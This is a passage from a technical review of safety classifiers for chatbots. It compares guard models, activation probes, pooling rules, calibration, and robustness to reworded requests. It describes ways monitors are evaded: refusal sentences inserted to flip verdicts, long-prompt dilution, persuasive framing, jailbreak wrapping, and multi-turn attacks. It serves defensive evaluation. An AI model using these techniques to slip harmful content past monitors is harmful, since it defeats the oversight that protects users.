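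This doesn't refute the original explanation, since most recent guards start as general language models. But developers now add more safety training on top. According to *TRACE* (2026), another guard benchmark, Meta trained the first Llama Guard on 13,997 examples in 2023, while Qwen3Guard's developers used 1.19 million in 2025 and YuFeng-XGuard's developers used 2.8 million in 2026.

### A shortcut learned from refusals

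More training data can also teach a guard the wrong rule. Guards that check a chatbot's replies need examples of harmful and harmless replies to dangerous requests. Developers often get the harmless ones from safety-trained chatbots, which refuse, and the harmful ones from chatbots without safety training, which comply. A guard can then reduce its training error by labeling any reply that shows signs of refusal as harmless.

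*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two widely used training sets for this pattern. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts carried the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, all but 114 of 19,750 did. Yet a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

To test whether nine guards from six families had learned the shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted a short sentence expressing refusal into harmful replies, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried three such sentences and, as a control, three neutral ones. Their flip rate is the share of all harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

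WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, had a flip rate of 37.7% with the refusal sentences and 0.7% with the neutral ones. It initially caught 67.4% of the harmful replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. The two guards trained on GR-Train had flip rates of 21.7% and 16.0% with the refusal sentences and about 5% with the neutral ones. On a second test set, WildGuard-7B's flip rate reached 59.4%.

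Two guards trained on a third dataset, Aegis2, had flip rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, so its harmless replies take more varied forms. This result fits the explanation that the training data causes the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. A stronger test would be to train the same model on both kinds of data.

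The shortcut depends on more than single words. WildGuard's flip rate rose as the inserted sentence expressed a refusal more completely, and a fragment of the same sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect. The guard responded to the sentence's meaning but reached the wrong conclusion, much as MiniMax's model did with quoted hate speech. Mistaking the reply for a refusal does not fully explain the error. Some guards separately classify whether a reply is a refusal, and in Qwen3Guard-8B only 19% of the flips to "harmless" came with a flip to "refusal".

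A designer can even write the shortcut into a classifier by hand. GLiGuard, a small encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, has separate outputs for harm and refusal. The pipeline Zaratiana and colleagues describe includes a rule that labels a reply as safe if a refusal is detected.

Feng and colleagues also found a way to repair a guard without retraining its weights. They gave many of its internal components an on/off switch and used an optimisation procedure to separate the components that preserved the guard's normal verdicts from those that reproduced the shortcut. Switching off the second group, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, cut the average flip rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. F1 on unaltered replies fell by 0.3 percentage points on one test set and rose by 2.5 on the other.

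The repair also worked when the refusal appeared in the middle or at the end of a reply, although the optimisation had used only replies that began with a refusal. But the main tests used the same three sentences as the optimisation, so they are weaker evidence that the repair works for other wordings. Developers must also know about a shortcut before they can remove it this way.

### Does size predict performance?

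Among guards from different developers, size predicts recall poorly. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters on 79,331 prompts. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models (p = 0.48). Qwen Guard, with four billion parameters, had the highest recall at 84%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had a recall of 25%.

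This ranking partly reflects how readily each guard flags prompts. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. The published precision and recall imply that, with that choice, it flagged 46% of the harmless prompts. If "controversial" counts as safe, its recall drops to 47%, which would put it in tenth place, and its false-positive rate falls to about 7%. Qwen Guard then has about the same false-positive rate as gpt-oss-safeguard, a larger model, but still catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts.

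The labels are a more serious problem. About 85% of the prompts, including every harmless one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, and their labels are thresholded scores from Google's Perspective classifier. The benchmark therefore largely measures agreement with Perspective, which makes errors of its own.

It also penalises guards for following a different policy. Llama Guard, whose standard policy has no category for profanity, missed 88% of it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, whose policy does list profanity, caught 85%. Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords, since it missed 19% of harmful prompts in categories they call explicit and 83% in those they call implicit. But a keyword filter would easily catch profanity, so the difference in policy seems a more likely reason for the misses.

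Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. The benchmark has the same difficulty. Its testers used the built-in policies of some guards but had to write a policy for those that expect one from the operator. Their policy for ShieldGemma is broader than the four categories its developer advertises. A guard's score in such a test depends partly on the testers' wording. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for every product, because products differ in whether a miss or a false flag is worse.

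Still, several comparisons show that a well-trained small model can match much larger ones on standard tests. In Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7% on harmful prompts, against 69.6% for the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 89.4% for the best guard, which has seven billion parameters. But on replies from XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that contain alarming words, GLiGuard scored 74.3% and WildGuard 94.7%. GLiGuard's developers list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still want to fix.

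The IBM study by Zizzo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the new datasets, the small encoder DeBERTa caught 91% of attacks, while Llama Guard 2, with eight billion parameters, caught 50%. Llama Guard 2 also had lower precision, at 45% against 53%. The researchers suggest that either public datasets cover attacks well enough for small classifiers to suffice, or the datasets are too narrow to show the advantage of large ones.

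All these comparisons mix the effects of size and training. Comparing small and large versions of the same guard removes much of the difference in training. The table shows Feng and colleagues' results on WildGuardTest, a standard set of chatbot replies, with the refusal sentence at the start of each reply.

| Guard family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | F1, small → large | Flip rate, small → large |
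|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 1 and 8 | 78.4% → 79.3% | 21.7% → 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 and 8 | 66.8% → 71.1% | 18.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 and 8 | 76.3% → 79.0% | 8.9% → 6.0% |

Within each family, the larger version did better on both measures, but its F1 was only modestly higher even though it was at least eight times the size. Across both test sets and all three positions of the refusal, the larger version had a lower flip rate in 16 of 18 comparisons. Size therefore seems to reduce reliance on this shortcut without removing it. The choice of training data can matter more than size. WildGuard, with seven billion parameters, had a higher flip rate than any of the one-billion-parameter guards.

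In OpenAI's multi-policy test, safety training raised scores more than model size did. Going from 20 to 120 billion parameters added 0.4 percentage points for the plain gpt-oss models and 2.7 for the safeguard versions, while safety training added 11.5 points to the smaller model and 13.8 to the larger.

### Can operators trust the scores?

Operators who send doubtful cases to a person need calibrated scores. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares the calibration of four guards with that of six general models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It tests them on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. It measures expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

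The general models were overconfident. Their confidence averaged 94%, but they were right 74% of the time. The guard models had a lower calibration error, about 0.13 against 0.205, and flagged fewer harmless items. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because the benchmarks include harms its policy doesn't cover.

General models of similar size also made very different errors with the same prompt. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. The success of leading general models in BELLS therefore doesn't mean that every small model will work well when prompted as a judge.

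A standard correction called temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence. It divides every score by a constant T, which the operator fits on labelled examples. With T = 5, a score of 5 becomes 1, and the probability of harm falls from 99% to 73%. In Hu's tests, this cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It changed no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing by a positive number never changes a score's sign. It also doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help an operator find more errors for human review. Sending the least confident half of the items to a person lowered the average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%, with or without the correction.

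## Can a small probe borrow a large model's robustness?

An activation probe reuses the monitored chatbot's computation, so it can have a few thousand weights and still draw on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Whether it works as well as a large model on unfamiliar text depends on how it combines information from different parts of a prompt and on its training data.

### How a linear probe scores a text

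Developers choose one layer of the monitored model, often near the middle. If x_j is that layer's activation at token j of a text, the probe gives the token the score

s_j = w · x_j + b.

The dot stands for a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the monitored model unchanged.

A probe and a TF-IDF classifier add up their inputs in the same way, but the probe's inputs carry more information. The activation at a word such as "flames" depends on all the words before it, because the model's layers have already combined them. The activations at the last few words of "Your place goes up in flames with you inside" may therefore resemble those of a plainer threat. If they do, a probe trained only on plain threats could still flag the sentence.

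A larger model may also make a probe easier to train. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and dishonest replies, and found that those on larger models needed fewer examples of what they had to detect.

### Pooling and long inputs

A probe has to turn its token scores into one score for the whole text, a step called pooling. The simplest rule takes the mean of the n token scores:

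score = (1/n) Σ s_j

Suppose a 100-token passage asks for help with an attack. Each of its tokens scores 8, every harmless token scores −2, and the threshold is 0. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is 3 and the probe flags the text. In general, the mean is

−2 + 10 × (100/n),

which drops below zero once the prompt is longer than 500 tokens. At 900,000 tokens it is −1.999, while an entirely harmless prompt gets −2. A lower threshold would not help, because ordinary differences between prompts are much larger than 0.001.

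Other pooling rules avoid this dilution to different degrees. The table shows five of them applied to the same invented scores. The last column is for a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score 8.

| Pooling rule | Harmful passage in 200 tokens | Harmful passage in 900,000 tokens | One stray token in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 8.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
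| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten-token rolling mean, then maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

Attention pooling takes a weighted mean, and the probe learns how much weight to give each token. In this example, a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. That is plenty in a short prompt, but the long prompt has about 9,000 harmless tokens for every harmful one, so the harmful passage gets only a tenth of the total weight.

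Taking the maximum token score prevents a long prompt from diluting a harmful passage's score, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe flags about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum reduces this problem. A moving average that gives equal weight to each new score and the running value still lets a single stray token reach 3. A rolling mean over ten tokens lowers that to −1, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more keeps its full score.

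A recurrent probe learns how to average. It keeps a small set of numbers as its state, h, and updates them at each token:

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t−1) + z_t c_t

Here c_t is the new information from the current token, and z_t, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state c_t replaces. With z_t fixed at 0.5, the update is the moving average. Because the probe computes z_t from the current token, it can keep evidence from an early message for thousands of tokens and then replace that evidence when the conversation changes.

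### Probes and separate classifiers with the same training data

Anthropic's 2025 study cleanly tests pooling. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate language-model classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some with disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that people wrote to defeat other classifiers.

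The mean-pooled probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, a language model that used 0.6% of the main model's compute. The moving-average probe performed better than a classifier that used about 2%, though worse than one that used 9%. The two probes were trained the same way and differed only in how they pooled token scores at test time, so the change in pooling alone moved the probe past two sizes of language model.

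A third version appended a question to the prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and applied the probe at the final token. This encourages the model to gather the relevant information at that token. It performed about as well as the moving average but needed more computation to process the question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding such a question when the operator has enough computation available, since the resulting probes needed less training data and generalised well.

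The study's best evidence for borrowed robustness comes from a classifier somewhat larger than a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the main model and got results close to those of a separate classifier that takes 25% as much compute to run as the main model. Retraining two to 16 layers did not clearly improve the results. On validation data, these partly retrained classifiers had a noticeably higher loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test. So they fit familiar prompts less well, but their performance fell less when the prompts changed. The researchers attribute this to the larger model underneath, though longer training might have improved the small separate classifiers.

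### Google DeepMind's results by type of shift

Kramár and colleagues examined more kinds of shift, using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, with no very long prompts or jailbreaks. For comparison, they also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the texts, so the probes and the judge used the same underlying model but produced their verdicts in different ways.

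The table shows error rates for four probes and the judge. The researchers used the selected probe for their later experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted means within ten-token windows, and uses the highest mean.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | |
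| Short coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
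| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The results for very long prompts follow the pattern of the invented example. The mean and attention probes missed most attacks. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe did well on both attacks and harmless prompts.

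Training on very long prompts also worked, cutting the share of long attacks that an attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. But activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of Google's chips at once, and the extra data handling made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without that expense by using a better pooling rule.

The selected probe borrowed Flash's robustness unevenly. It missed fewer known jailbreaks and fewer attacks in very long prompts than the judge did, but about twice as many multi-turn attacks and twice as many requests rewritten as stories. It was weak on multi-turn attacks even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. An attack that builds up over several turns may not contain any ten-token window that looks harmful by itself, which would put this pooling rule at a disadvantage.

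No method had the lowest error on every test set. One maximum-pooled probe had or tied for the lowest miss rate on four of the five sets of attacks, but it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts.

### How the weighted error ranks the probes

Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates e_i into one number,

E = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i,

using the same weights as for setting thresholds, with 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic because attacks are so rare. Missed attacks are supposed to have a weight of 5, but the published totals match the published error rates only if that weight is 2.

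The mean-pooled probe misses 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, but with that lower weight, these misses add only 1.7 percentage points to its total. The moving-average probe flags 13.6% of very long harmless prompts, which adds 5.9 points to its total, so it ranks lower. With a weight of 5 for misses, the order reverses, and the mean-pooled probe's total is about 12.3%, compared with 8.5% for the moving-average probe.

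The comparison with the prompted models changes less. With the weights that reproduce the published totals, Flash has an error of 2.0%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.2%, the selected probe 2.6% and the smaller Flash Lite 3.7%. With a weight of 5, the figures are about 3.1%, 4.1%, 4.2% and 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperformed every language model, but their own table has Flash ahead of all the probes. A fairer reading is that the selected probe came close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. (A cascade that passed uncertain prompts from the probe to Flash did slightly better than either.)

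Some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled those runs, the best new designs beat both linear probes in almost every sample but were indistinguishable from one another.

### A recurrent probe for long conversations

Windowed pooling can miss harm that depends on earlier messages. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* with a recurrent probe, the Iris Cyber Probe. It monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI, for cyber misuse in long sessions where the model runs commands and uses other tools.

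The probe has 349,697 parameters. Beam's activation at the chosen layer is a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe reduces this list to 64 numbers, then uses them to update a recurrent state of 128 numbers. The reduction step accounts for about 94% of the parameters.

To produce training labels, a language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A judge then worked through a fixed decision graph of policy questions for each chunk, using several model calls. When it was uncertain, it asked more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks. The procedure is far too slow for live traffic, but a probe trained on the labels learns some of the judge's ability and can score every token.

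Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi received the policy and judged each chunk in a single call. The researchers set both classifiers' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then left them unchanged for every test.

| Items flagged | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
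| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The 20-point advantage on harmful chunks comes with more false flags on harmless ones, and it shrinks to 1.5 points for whole conversations. So at this setting the probe is mainly better at finding where in a conversation the harm occurs. With a stricter threshold, intended to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe also caught more harmful conversations (80.2% against 64.9%), with slightly fewer false flags.

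Many of the probe's false flags occurred in harmful conversations. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations but only 0.8% of the chunks in harmless conversations. When the researchers inspected flagged chunks from the harmful conversations, many appeared to be harmful, so the judge may have mislabeled some of them as harmless.

The labels also favour the probe. The same judging procedure labelled the training and test chunks, and the probe had learned its decision boundary from a million examples, while Kimi had only a written policy. The test excluded chunks on which the judge's branches disagreed, although live traffic will include such cases. The result shows that a specialised probe can outperform a much larger general model on the task the probe was trained for. Testing the effect of size would require fine-tuning Kimi on the same labels.

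Comparing probes with each other removes the difference in training data. A version with no memory, which applied a small neural network to each token separately, caught 83.3% of harmful chunks, but for whole conversations it was nearly as good as Iris, at 92.7%. The two designs performed similarly when trained on 10,000 chunks, and the recurrent one did better with more data. In a separate experiment, probes trained only on labels for whole conversations were slightly better at flagging harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harmful chunks.

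### Where the language models did better

The last three rows of the table come from traffic unlike the long conversations that Iris was trained on, and the probe loses its advantage there. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless isolated requests, Iris flagged more of both kinds than Kimi did, so Alfano and colleagues also compared how well each classifier ranked the requests at false-positive rates below 10%, on the same scale as AUROC. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.893, GLM-5.3 Flash 0.889, Kimi 0.877 and Iris 0.867. The standard errors are around 0.01, so Kimi's lead over Iris could be chance, though DeepSeek's probably is not. Iris came last on this measure but had the highest AUROC over all false-positive rates, so the ranking again depends on the measure chosen.

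The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi flagged one and GLM flagged none. The probe had many more chances to raise a false alarm because it scored every token, whereas the language models judged each session as a whole, or in a few parts if it was too long. However, an interrupted session inconveniences a programmer just as much under either scoring method.

Performance also varied with the source of the conversations, even though the training data included all of the sources. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the researchers' synthetic data and 72.7% of those from real deployments. It also flagged 1.3% of harmless deployment conversations, compared with 0.2% of harmless synthetic ones. Testing on synthetic conversations alone would have considerably overstated the probe's performance on live traffic.

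Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks recorded by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Before monitoring, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. At the 5% setting, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged by the end of the reply. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack went unflagged. Shade had attacked Beam without feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks from an attacker who could see which attempts it flagged.

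OpenAI researchers published a related design in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Alfano and colleagues describe it as a small neural network applied to each token, followed by attention pooling with decay, with one training label per turn. The decay presumably makes older tokens count for less, which would limit dilution in long conversations. A plain attention probe was the worst of the six designs at ranking harmful chunks in the Iris comparison, but it had no decay and was trained on different labels, so its result is poor evidence about OpenAI's version.

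### Probes in use

Google has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own models for misbehaviour, a different task from detecting misuse by users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as the first layer of a monitoring system, followed by a model-based reviewer and investigating agents. According to SecurityWeek, the probes check the model's activations at every token it generates.

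Checking every token adds little arithmetic but can still slow a service down. Reflection AI served Beam on four graphics cards to 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four cards, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own card cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

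A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial chatbot service usually lack. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an update to the model can make the probe unreliable even if the traffic stays the same, because the probe's weights fit the internal representations of one version of the model.

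## Which classifiers survive rewording that keeps the meaning?

People can make the same harmful request in slang, as a question, or inside an argument about why the answer would do good. Mishra and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of how classifiers handle rewording, because they trained word-based classifiers, embedding classifiers and probes on the same examples. The best probes and embedding classifiers ranked reworded prompts about equally well, ahead of a TF-IDF classifier. But none of them clearly caught more harmful prompts than the monitored chatbots already refused.

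### A test set with misleading wording

The test set contains 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. Most of the harmful ones come from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that measures which unsafe requests chatbots refuse. To create one group of harmless prompts, a language model replaced a word or two in ordinary requests with violent or criminal-sounding words, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination". A second model checked that the meaning of each request had stayed the same.

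The researchers ran 15 open chatbots with 3 to 32 billion parameters on these prompts. The last column shows the share that the median chatbot refused.

| Rewording | Label | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes (slang, dialect, technical terms, question form, misspelling) | Harmful | 662 | 65% |
| Persuasive framing (an argument that makes the request seem legitimate) | Harmful | 750 | 5% |
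| Jailbreak wrapping | Harmful | 300 | 24% |
| Jailbreak wrapping | Harmless | 300 | 4% |
| Alarming words | Harmless | 236 | 4% |

Over the whole set, the median chatbot refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. In the comparisons below, every classifier has the same false-positive rate as the chatbot it is compared with, counting each refusal of a harmless prompt as a false positive.

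The first four classifiers below learned from the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. Llama Guard 3 received no extra training. The probe and Latent Guard both use activations, and both score the last token of the user's request.

| Classifier | AUROC, familiar prompts | AUROC, reworded prompts | Harmful reworded prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Embedding, logistic regression | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 33% |
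| Linear probe | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Latent Guard | at least 0.998 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Chatbot's own refusal | – | – | 32% |

The near-perfect scores on familiar prompts would not have helped an operator choose a classifier for reworded ones. Latent Guard and the linear probe tie on familiar prompts, but their scores differ by 0.16 on reworded prompts. The TF-IDF classifier, the embedding classifier, the probe and Llama Guard all lose about 0.2 when prompts are reworded, so the simplest does not lose much more than the largest. The probe and Llama Guard have the same AUROC on reworded prompts, but Llama Guard catches more harmful prompts at the matched false-positive rate.

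The probe needed many labeled examples to match the embedding classifier. With 500 examples per class, the best classifier using activations at this position had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the embedding classifier.

### Why the TF-IDF classifier outranked Latent Guard

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a chatbot represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. They introduced Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the harmfulness representation and could therefore catch harmful requests that the chatbot wrongly answers.

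Latent Guard needs very little training. The developer averages a layer's activations over 100 harmful requests that the chatbot refused, and again over 100 harmless ones that it answered. A new request gets the score

score = mean over layers of [cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)],

where h is the request's activation, m₁ the harmful average and m₀ the harmless one. The cosine, cos, measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Latent Guard flags the request if it is at least as similar to the harmful average as to the harmless one.

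The original version of Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 on the reworded prompts, and the TF-IDF classifier ranked them better for all 15 chatbots. The TF-IDF classifier had 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same examples raised its median only to 0.65. But at the matched false-positive rate, the two caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts, so the TF-IDF classifier's better ranking would have helped an operator little at that setting.

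Latent Guard's weakness comes largely from its scoring rule, since the activations contain most of the information that its score doesn't capture. Using one layer instead of averaging over all of them raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, and learning a separate weight for each coordinate raised it to 0.81.

### Which rewording hurts which classifier

**Surface changes**, such as slang and dialect, have a limited effect on detection. They lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 with 100 examples per class and by 0.02 with 2,000. The chatbots themselves refused 65% of these prompts, while most of the classifiers that use activations at the end of the request caught 30–62%. Some surface changes even increase refusals. *SORRY-Bench* found that six of eight chatbots refused unsafe requests slightly more often when they were phrased as questions.

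Persuasive framing removes the most refusals. It also lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the chatbot, and more training data did not help. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class avoided this drop, but the embedding classifiers did not. On framed prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the logistic regression embedding classifier's, and the probe scored higher for all 15 chatbots. This is the clearest advantage of activations in the study. Over the whole test set, the difference shrinks to 0.015, so the probe must do less well against the embedding classifier on other prompts.

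When requests that Llama Guard 3 had flagged were reworded with persuasive framing, it flagged only 11% of them. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.03, so it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, but most of the reworded requests scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would recover many of them.

**Jailbreak wrapping** makes Latent Guard's threshold unreliable and also weakens its ability to score harmful requests above harmless ones. At the published threshold, the version monitoring Qwen3-32B passed 80% of wrapped harmful requests, while the version monitoring Gemma-3-12B flagged 79% of wrapped harmless ones. For every chatbot, these two error rates added up to between 78% and 96%, compared with 100% for random guessing. Llama Guard's total was 50%, as it passed 43% of the harmful requests and flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

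Probes with enough training data have less trouble with **alarming words** in harmless requests. When the researchers set thresholds using only these harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the chatbots refused, while an embedding classifier with a hidden layer caught only three points more. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Its training data included many harmless requests with alarming words, which may explain why it learned to pass those but not the wrapped ones.

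### Why earlier results favoured Latent Guard

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Latent Guard's developers, reports the opposite ranking. On persuasive prompts, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with the Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3 reached 17.8%.

The choice of threshold probably explains much of the conflict. Accuracy on harmful prompts alone is recall, which depends on the threshold. Mishra and colleagues reproduced the effect by setting thresholds to flag about 1% of familiar harmless prompts, the share that the median chatbot refused. A linear probe with its threshold set this way flagged 72% of the framed harmful prompts that the chatbots had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and the original Latent Guard flagged 30%, whereas an operator who had tested only on familiar traffic would have expected about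 1%.

### Judgment of harm and plan to refuse

A monitor that uses a chatbot's activations could detect two different things. One is a judgment of the request, based on its topic and what it asks for. The other is the chatbot's plan for its reply. Mishra and colleagues write the score as

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise.

If b is large, the monitor fails on the same prompts as the chatbot. An argument that persuades the chatbot to answer weakens its plan to refuse, which also lowers the monitor's score. Such a monitor can still have an excellent AUROC on ordinary prompts, because chatbots refuse most plainly harmful requests and few harmless ones.

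Chat software marks the start of the chatbot's turn by adding a few fixed tokens after the user's request. The chatbot has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but it begins its reply from the last fixed token, so a plan to refuse should be easiest to detect there.

To test this, the researchers compared pairs of chatbots on prompts that one refused and the other answered. They measured how well each chatbot's monitor ranked the prompts its own chatbot refused above the rest, then combined the two AUROCs:

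Π = AUROC(A) + AUROC(B) − 1

Suppose the two monitors always agree on a prompt's score. If that score predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it must predict B's with 0.3, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, and Π is zero. If each monitor instead predicts its own chatbot's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π is 0.4, so the scores contain information about the individual chatbot's decision.

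On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 when applied at the end of the request and 0.42 when applied just before the reply. The probability that a chatbot's reply would begin with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts at the end of the request and 44% just before the reply, while the chatbots refused 32%.

Most of the prompts the classifier flagged were ones the chatbots also refused. It caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the chatbots refused and 18% of those they answered. The 18% overstates how much the classifier adds, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Another language model examined 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, and judged that 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that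 used none of the listed phrases.

The same pattern held across 38 combinations of scoring rule, token position and training data. Combinations with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the chatbots' refusals by 4 to 10 percentage points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points.

A separate classifier has no access to the chatbot's plan, but it can still miss the harmful prompts that the chatbot answers. Llama Guard caught 19% of those prompts. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, caught 52% of them and 67% of all harmful prompts. The researchers gave Jev a written definition of harm and some examples. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, so its success can't be attributed to scale.

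### Limits of the comparison

The shared training examples allow a fair comparison of word counts, embeddings and activations, but they don't isolate the effect of classifier size. Isolating it would require fine-tuning a large guard model on the same 4,000 examples. Llama Guard 3 is the only guard model in the study, and its developers may have trained it on some of the public benchmarks that supplied the test prompts.

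The probes are also simpler than the best ones in use. Each reads a single token position, so the results may not apply to probes that pool evidence across a prompt. The monitored chatbots are all open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

The matched false-positive rate of 4.5% means about 24 wrongly flagged harmless prompts for a typical chatbot, and the ranking could change at a stricter rate such as 0.1%. The ranking also depends on the mix of rewordings. On persuasive prompts alone, most classifiers that use activations catch more than the chatbots' refusals do. The best one that reads activations at the end of the request catches 26%, compared with 5% for refusals.

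### Softer wording without an argument

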